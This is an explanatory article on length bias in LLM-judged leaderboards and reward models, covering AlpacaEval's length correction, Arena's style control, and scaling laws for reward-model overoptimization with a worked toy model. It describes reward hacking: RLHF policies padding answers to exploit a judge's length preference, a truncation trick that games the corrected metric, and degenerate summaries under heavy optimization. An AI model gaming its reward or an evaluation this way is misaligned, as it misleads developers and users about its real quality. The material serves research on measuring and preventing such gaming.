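The model appears to beat the baseline with a win rate of 58.8 percent, but its win rate falls to 38.2 percent after controlling for length. A policy that had learned mainly to write longer responses could produce this pattern.

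### Agreement with people and resistance to gaming

Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected scores against Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is suggestive but could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favor long answers, and Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard". If the improvement is real, it is probably because the automated judge had favored length more than the voters did.

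The correction changed some rankings a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel fell eight places. Snorkel had trained it with direct preference optimization and used best-of-16 sampling, and its answers were 28 percent longer than the baseline's. The correction lowered its win rate from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and raised Claude 3 Opus's from 29.0 to 40.4 percent, putting Claude ahead. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

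To measure gameability, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three prompt versions by its average win rate. The correction reduced this from about 25 percent to 10 percent, but its effect varied by model. The win-rate gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 percentage points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 13.8 to 12.2 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it grew from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved if the concise answers left out something useful.

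The form of the regression suggests another reason. For each model, φ is estimated from differences between prompts, so some answers must be much longer than the baseline's and some must not. If a model pads every answer by about the same amount, there is little variation from which to estimate φ, and the benefit of the padding ends up in θ, which the correction doesn't remove.

A developer can also game the correction by keeping only the answers that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting the rest to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9 percent. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor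 results to the model term first. This lowered the attack's length-controlled win rate to 12.2 percent and had almost no effect on entries that were not gamed.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" also compares its correction with two simpler ones. A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. A length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate on prompts where it wrote less.

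| Metric | Points gained by truncation | Gameability | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Balancing does badly against truncation because a few answers can make up one of its two groups and so determine half the score. Normalizing works surprisingly well for such a simple method and resists truncation better than the regression does.

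### Is a preference for length a bias?

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes answers should be compared at equal length. But longer answers often win for good reasons. If a model writes more than the baseline mainly when it has something useful to add, the regression attributes those wins to length, and setting the length term to zero removes credit for them.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between two components of the win rate. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in a response, which does depend on length. In their experiments, length affected the judge's verdicts through information mass. This suggests that judges respond partly to what the extra words contain, though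 a reader may not want all of that information.

The best argument for correcting for length anyway is that developers optimize for benchmarks. Length may be a fair sign of quality among models that nobody has tuned to the judge, but it stops being one once developers learn that asking a model for more detail raises its score. Padding is also much easier to produce than better content. It may be reasonable for a public leaderboard to undervalue some informative answers if that keeps padding from raising scores.

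This drawback matters more in a reward model, which shapes every answer the policy learns to give. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the value of length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want a full answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a sentence. Their reward model computes separate scores for quality and length, and a third component sets the weight of the length score based on the prompt.

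They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary reward model and two debiased ones on the WebGPT data. One debiased model used balanced data, and the other used ODIN, which separates length from quality but treats every prompt alike.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with length | Policy's average length | Policy's wins and losses against the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
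| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37%, 28% |

Both uniform methods reduced accuracy, while the adaptive one raised it slightly and removed almost all of the overall correlation with length. GPT-4o judged the policies, so its preference for longer answers, if it has one, could account for some of the adaptive policy's lead over the two uniform policies, whose answers were shorter. That preference can't explain why the adaptive policy beat the ordinary one, which wrote longer answers.

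Bu and colleagues also report that the ordinary model failed on 64 percent of "length-neutral" comparisons but only 19 percent of "length-sensitive" ones, and that debiasing evened out the two rates. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they sorted the comparisons by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by the question. A model that favors length would therefore tend to do well on one group and badly on the other, whatever the questions were.

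Adjusting the length correction to each question makes more sense in principle than applying a uniform one, but the adaptive model learns how long each answer should be from the same preference labels that produced the bias. If annotators overvalued long answers to some kinds of question, the model can learn that mistake as a legitimate preference.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) proposes avoiding this problem by putting the desired length in the prompt. Without a word limit, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper adds limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts, setting each at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Any answer over the limit loses automatically. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49 percent of the time and won 29 percent of its comparisons,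 while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10 percent of the time and won 39 percent. This method makes excess length an objective failure, but a judge may still favor the longer of two answers that are both within the limit.

### Style control and leaderboards in 2026

Human votes raise the same problem, and Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one strength score per model. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists:

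P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + Σ γₖ·zₖ ),

where zₖ is the difference in one style feature and γₖ is its estimated effect on votes. The ranking then uses only the strength scores.

Arena's style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length before normalizing it. A gap of 20 tokens comes to 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps the same. Arena also estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each, so style control can lower the score of a model that pads every answer equally.

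Length had the largest effect of any style feature. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational, so the regression may count some improvements in quality as style. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They proposed randomized trials to separate the effects of style and quality.

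Chatbot Arena was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that style control was still part of its ranking method in 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so a model can have two different ranks based on the same votes. Its web development, image and video rankings have no style-controlled version.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the version without style control the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This is consistent with the argument for treating length differently depending on the task. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in a new source of votes, one toward the model on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier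 turns of the conversation.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar approach for the company's leaderboard of human votes, with controls for response length, formatting and loading time.

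## How measured quality rises and then falls as optimization proceeds

A win rate for a finished policy measures quality at only one distance from the reference policy. To find out whether more optimization would have helped or hurt, researchers have to measure quality at many distances, using a judge other than the reward model.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure how optimization affects summary quality. They trained a series of summarization policies with PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty coefficient. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

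The policy's divergence from the supervised model was very sensitive to the penalty coefficient. With this reward model, halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats. A coefficient of 0.07 produced a divergence of 9.4 nats.

One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. Given a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a misspelled plea for help. Its summaries of other posts, about gymnastics or a secretive girlfriend, used much the same template. Stiennon and colleagues describe these summaries as long and low in quality, though they still reflected the rough gist of the posts. The KL penalty is meant to prevent both problems seen here: the policy collapsed onto one kind of response, and its output was unlike the text the reward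 model was trained on.

Length could have explained some of the earlier improvement, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries than people did. The researchers limited this effect by keeping only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens. They also fitted a logistic regression, similar to the one AlpacaEval adopted four years later, that controlled for the log of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. At equal length, labelers' preference for the trained policies' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, but they still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65 percent of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model.

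Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length. However, this correction for length covered the final policies, not the series whose measured quality rose and then fell. The reward model also favored longer summaries slightly more than people did. Given two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 57 percent of the time, and the reward model of the same size chose it 60 percent.

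### A gold reward model in place of people

Mapping such a curve in detail with human judges is expensive because the differences are small and every point needs many labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters and used its score, the gold reward, as a stand-in for true quality.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. sampled pairs of responses and labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held out a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. Since the gold model could easily score any response, they could track the gold reward throughout optimization.

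This design measures the errors a proxy makes in learning from the gold model's labels, but not the gold model's own errors. One of the paper's examples shows that the gold model does make errors. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n sampling with n = 10 returned the usual answer, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of the usual answer.

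Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts gave smooth curves. For every proxy, gold reward first rose and then fell.

### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let R(d) be the average gold reward, set to zero for the initial policy. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

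reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method and reward model. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in all the reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty.

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd reaches zero, and its value there is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mislabels the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score. The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

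For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β·e^(α/β − 1). The curve falls more slowly after the peak because log d grows more slowly than d.

The table below uses invented constants: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
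| Gold reward, best-of-n | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | out of reach |
| Gold reward, reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.64 |

With best-of-n, measured quality peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at nearly the same quality, but at 16 nats, and longer training can take it to 64 nats and beyond.

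The best-of-n law has better evidence than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They had no comparable advance test for the reinforcement learning law. Its slope is also infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for policies very close to the initial one. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting formula extrapolated much less well.

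There is a theoretical reason to use the square root of KL. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let r be the proxy reward and t one divided by the penalty coefficient. When t is small, which means that the penalty is strong:

- average true quality rises by about t·Cov(quality, r), so the gain is proportional to t;
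- the KL divergence is about t²·Var(r)/2, so it is proportional to t².

Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ √2 · ρ · σ · √KL,

where ρ is the correlation between proxy reward and true quality under the reference policy and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. With a correlation of 0.5, a divergence of 0.1 nats buys a gain of about 0.22 standard deviations.

The next term in the approximation is proportional to KL itself, so the gain has the form A√KL + B·KL. This matches the best-of-n law with A = α and B = −β, but it doesn't explain why quality falls, because the approximation holds only near the reference policy. Choi and colleagues tested it only up to 0.1 nats, and they caution that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, not that quality will eventually decline.

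### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reward model delays overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons and optimized the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only the fitted β fell as size increased. With the invented constants above, cutting β from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the peak gold reward from about 1.0 to 1.5 and moves the peak from 16 nats to 55.

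More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of all sizes barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same data repeatedly made almost no difference. Averaged over proxy sizes, validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

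Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

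Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data. Their results supported this only weakly, and a newer experiment is evidence against relying on validation accuracy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the gold model.

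The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 on an Elo scale (a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess) and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with a verdict-only judge of the same size peaked at 961.

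This is evidence that the rise and fall still occurs with recent models. It is less clear that reasoning caused the difference, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods. A smaller check with another learned judge was inconclusive. A plausible lesson is that accuracy on a fixed dataset measures how well a judge grades ordinary responses, while optimization depends on how it grades the unusual responses the policy learns to write.

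### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues next trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several KL penalty coefficients. If the penalty guided the policy toward better responses, a penalized run should have a higher gold reward than an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence.

Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty coefficient. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that starting point, with the same gold reward that an unpenalized run had at the same divergence. The penalty's effect on gold reward was therefore equivalent to early stopping.

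Penalized runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs at the same KL divergence. This fits the theory, since the optimal policy under the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence. The penalty discourages changes that move the policy without raising its proxy reward. In this experiment, however, the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that penalized training must therefore produce a different policy, even if its gold reward is no better.

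These results can be reconciled with the experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Singhal and colleagues in which removing the penalty hurt. Those experiments compared policies at the end of training, when an unpenalized policy has usually moved further from its starting point. A penalty that only stops the policy earlier would still improve the final result if training would otherwise run past the peak.

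Early stopping helps only if training stops near the point where measured quality peaks. The policy can settle well past that peak if the KL penalty is weak, or far short of it if the penalty is strong. The proxy reward doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising both before and after it. A developer therefore needs another measure of quality, such as periodic human comparisons, to choose the penalty coefficient.

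Stopping optimization early can also sacrifice reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops optimization before true reward can start to fall, using abstract decision problems rather than language models. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem.

Gao and colleagues attach two caveats to their finding. They mostly used default PPO settings and had seen some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to these settings. Also, even without an explicit penalty, PPO limits each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy. The researchers did not know why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The experiment therefore compares PPO with and without an additional penalty. Another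 algorithm, or PPO with other settings, could give a different result.

### Why KL cannot compare different methods

KL divergence is a good predictor of gold reward within a single method but is misleading for comparisons across methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward as best-of-n at a far higher KL, and it also reached the point of overoptimization at a higher KL.

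Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning move away from the initial policy at different rates. Best-of-n chooses among responses the initial policy already gives, and its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

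A more general reason is that KL includes every change in probability, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the reference policy opens 1 percent of its answers with the word "Certainly", and training produces a policy that always does so but is otherwise the same. The divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-n with 270 samples, yet the answers are no better or worse. A policy can also change completely on a few prompts while its average divergence stays small. If it moves 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and does not change on the rest, the average is 0.1 nats.

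When Choi and colleagues trained a policy instead of calculating the optimal one, it achieved only about half of the theoretical gain at the same KL divergence.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward. At equal KL, reinforcement learning looks worse at first and better once best-of-n has declined far enough. A KL limit that works for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to where to stop PPO.

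### Three ways a proxy can mislead

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification to separate several causes, and illustrate two of them with answer length.

**Regressional Goodhart** results from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is X̂ = X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise. A response with an unusually high proxy reward probably has both high quality and lucky noise, so its gold reward tends to be lower than its score suggests. If X and Z are both normally distributed, then

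E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The final fraction is the share of each extra point of proxy reward that reflects real quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, the share is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better than average. If the noise variance is nine times the quality variance, the share falls to one tenth.

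However, the share is positive whenever quality varies, so under this formula selecting for a higher proxy reward always raises the expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues prove that approximately the same result holds when the noise is confined to a small range instead of being normally distributed. Since their measured gold rewards did fall, either the noise had some other distribution or something else caused the fall.

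**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length. A policy trained with it then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

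**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, so length predicts quality in the data. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no more informative. In these experiments, the effect would resemble noise because some of the optimization would go into a feature that doesn't improve quality.

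If length is a harmless by-product of informativeness, rewarding it wastes effort but need not make answers worse. Quality falls when the extra length does harm, for instance by making the answer hard to find, and the reward model keeps rewarding it. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policies seem closer to the first case, since the judges had no clear preference between the ordinary policy and one whose answers were little more than half as long. The garbled summaries at 250 nats are a clearer example of extremal failure.

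Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall in their curves, and so of the fitted β. If so, the smaller β of larger proxies would mean that they extrapolate better. They also think noise is part of the reason α is lower than the initial slope of the proxy reward. The experiments don't directly test these interpretations of the fitted constants.

If bad extrapolation by the reward model causes the fall, limiting distance from the initial policy is only a rough substitute for staying where the reward model has training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the two approaches and gives this explanation some further support. With a KL penalty, across a range of coefficients, gold reward kept rising only while the policy stayed close to the initial one. The paper's own method, which estimates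 the region that the reward model's training data cover, avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences.

Another way to deal with extrapolation is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

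R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining thus adds β·d·log k, which offsets some of the loss associated with β but leaves α unchanged. The formula can't hold for every k, because the gain would then grow without limit as the stages got shorter.

Their classification has a fourth category, adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues believed their models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted laws might not hold for models that could.

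### How large a KL budget the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this gap. They ask how much quality a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, and find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

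√( min{ log M, K } ).

Whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the data or the KL budget, sets the limit.

Their theoretical model treats optimization as a search among possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a valid candidate with probability p, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another. The developer chooses M pairs without knowing their rewards and learns which response in each pair is better. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain Δ is how much more than μ the optimized policy earns, and the theorem states that

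Δ ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof establishes two separate limits.

The first comes from the KL budget. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t·(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Since R is normal under the reference policy, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

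Δ ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Choi and colleagues' approximation gives the same value for a proxy that correlates perfectly with true quality, so an imperfect proxy falls short of this limit from the start of optimization.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and they give no information about any others, which therefore average μ. On average, at most 2pM of the responses in the data are valid candidates, and no policy can do better than to pick the best of them. The best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2·log N) on average. Allowing for choosing a response outside the data, this gives Δ ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

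Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. The developer compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses to rank them all, then draws about e^K valid candidates from the set and keeps the highest-ranked. For large M and K, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law, but they can reduce the gain when data are scarce.

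To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n up to 8,192. They fitted a curve to the peaks from ten dataset sizes.

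For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(log M) and log M explained 99.2 and 99.0 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, and a statistical test could not distinguish between them. Curves based on √M and M explained 80 and 57 percent. For the two larger proxies, the test favored √(log M) over log M when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the fits explained about 95 to 96 percent of the variation. Replacing best-of-n with an approximation of the optimal KL-penalized policy made little difference.

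The experiment provides good evidence that gains grow very slowly with more data, but more limited support for the theory. The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but they were not for the four prompts the researchers examined. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The results therefore describe the benefit of adding prompts and may not apply to adding comparisons for the same prompts. The researchers used the gold reward to find each peak, so they tested its height but not whether the theory can predict where it occurs.

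According to the theory, the KL budget should be K ≈ log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors without raising the limit on quality. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, justifies only about 0.7 more nats. For best-of-n, whose divergence is roughly log n − 1, n should increase in proportion to M.

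If p is 0.01, the recommended budget is 6.9 nats with 100,000 comparisons and 9.2 nats with a million. The tenfold increase in data raises the attainable gain by about 15 percent.

The theorem gives an upper bound on quality but does not imply that quality falls beyond the recommended budget. In the theorem's construction, the proxy reward of each response is its expected gold reward given the data, so optimizing the proxy harder never lowers quality on average. Real reward models lack this property, and their errors can make quality decline instead of leveling off.

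The rule also doesn't determine the KL budget for PPO, because nobody can measure p directly and PPO typically needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. A developer would still have to find a good budget by measuring quality at several divergences. The rule is more useful once they have found one, because it suggests that a much larger preference dataset justifies only a slightly larger budget.

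## A worked model of a KL penalty acting on a length-biased reward

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much of a policy's change is padding and how much is better content. The toy model below makes this easier to see because it can be solved exactly. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Suppose each response to a prompt has a content quality q and a length. Under the reference policy, q follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. Length follows an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. Let x be the number of tokens by which a response exceeds the reference policy's average length, so x is negative for shorter responses. Then

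proxy reward = q + 0.01x

true quality = q + 0.01x − 0.00005x².

The proxy reward and true quality agree closely for responses of ordinary length. Fifty extra tokens add 0.375 points of true quality and 0.5 points of proxy reward. A hundred extra tokens add 0.5 points of true quality, the most that length can add. Two hundred add no true quality but 2 points of proxy reward. The length bias is the proxy reward minus true quality, which is 0.00005x² for x extra tokens.

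It is realistic to assume that some extra length helps. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges this.

### Solving for the best policy

As before, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the same family of policies maximizes reward under a fixed limit on KL divergence. Choosing β therefore amounts to choosing a KL budget.

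Because q and x are independent and the proxy reward adds them, each can be solved separately. Take a normal variable z with mean 0 and variance v, and suppose the reward contains the term c·z. The new density is proportional to

exp( −z²/(2v) + c·z/β ),

and completing the square turns the exponent into −(z − v·c/β)²/(2v) plus a constant. The result is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of v·c/β. Its KL divergence from the original is the squared shift divided by 2v.

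For content, v = 0.0625 and c = 1, so average content quality rises by 0.0625/β. For length, v = 2,500 and c = 0.01, so the average response grows by 25/β tokens. The KL divergence is

0.03125/β² + 0.125/β² = 0.15625/β².

To find the change in true quality, note that the average of x² is its variance plus the square of its mean. The variance is the same before and after training, so it cancels, leaving

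change in true quality = 0.3125/β − 0.03125/β².

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Extra tokens | Gain in content | Gain in proxy reward | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | +0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.75 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 125 | 0.31 | 1.56 | +0.78 |
| 0.125 | 10.0 | 200 | 0.50 | 2.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 250 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at β = 0.2, and overoptimization begins below that. At the peak, the average response is already 25 tokens too long, but better content makes up for the extra length. At β = 0.1, the content is the best in the table, but padding cancels the whole improvement.

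### The penalty does not change the mix

Length contributes 0.25/β of the 0.3125/β gain in proxy reward, or 80 percent at every value of β. Halving β doubles both the improvement in content and the padding. A stronger penalty therefore reduces padding only by reducing the improvement in content by the same proportion.

Length supplies 80 percent of the gain because it accounts for 80 percent of the variance in proxy reward among the reference policy's responses. Optimization divides the gain in proportion to variance, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for a proxy with normal noise. If the standard deviation of length were 25 tokens instead of 50, length would supply half of the gain.

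Singhal and colleagues trained policies at β = 0.04 and β = 0.12, which allows a partial check of the toy model. In the model, comparing responses of equal length, as they did, would give a non-length share of 20 percent at both settings. Tripling β would also cut the added length and the proxy gain to a third.

| From β = 0.04 to β = 0.12 | Toy model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
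| Share of gain not due to length | unchanged | 2% to 15% | 53% to 57% | 27% to 19% |
| Tokens added by training | cut to a third | 130 to 20 | 54 to 47 | 35 to 38 |
| Gain in average proxy reward | cut to a third | 0.70 to 0.39 | 0.69 to 0.25 | 1.1 to 0.8 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that the share of the gain due to length stays consistent when they change PPO, and this is nearly true on Stack. On WebGPT the non-length share rose, though only to about 8 percent if the total gain is instead taken from the last row of the table. On RLCD the non-length share fell. A stronger penalty therefore did not consistently favor content, which is roughly what the toy model predicts.

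The toy model does much worse at predicting the size of the changes. Only the proxy gain on Stack fell to about a third, as predicted. Added length fell far more than predicted on WebGPT, hardly changed on Stack and rose slightly on RLCD, which can't happen in the toy model. One likely reason is that training capped generation at 156 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD and at 256 on Stack, whereas the toy model has no limit on length. PPO may also have been some way from the optimum after 150 to 200 steps.

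### Where the rise and fall come from

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which here equals 0.395/β. Substituting gives

change in true quality = 0.79d − 0.2d².

This is the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. The gain in proxy reward is 0.79d, so the two curves start with the same slope and then separate by 0.2d². This gap comes entirely from the squared term in the value of length, and it is extremal Goodhart in Gao and colleagues' classification.

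The matching form is encouraging but weak evidence about real reward models, since many kinds of error would produce a similar curve. The toy model's derivation is also for the optimal penalized policy, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to their reinforcement learning runs.

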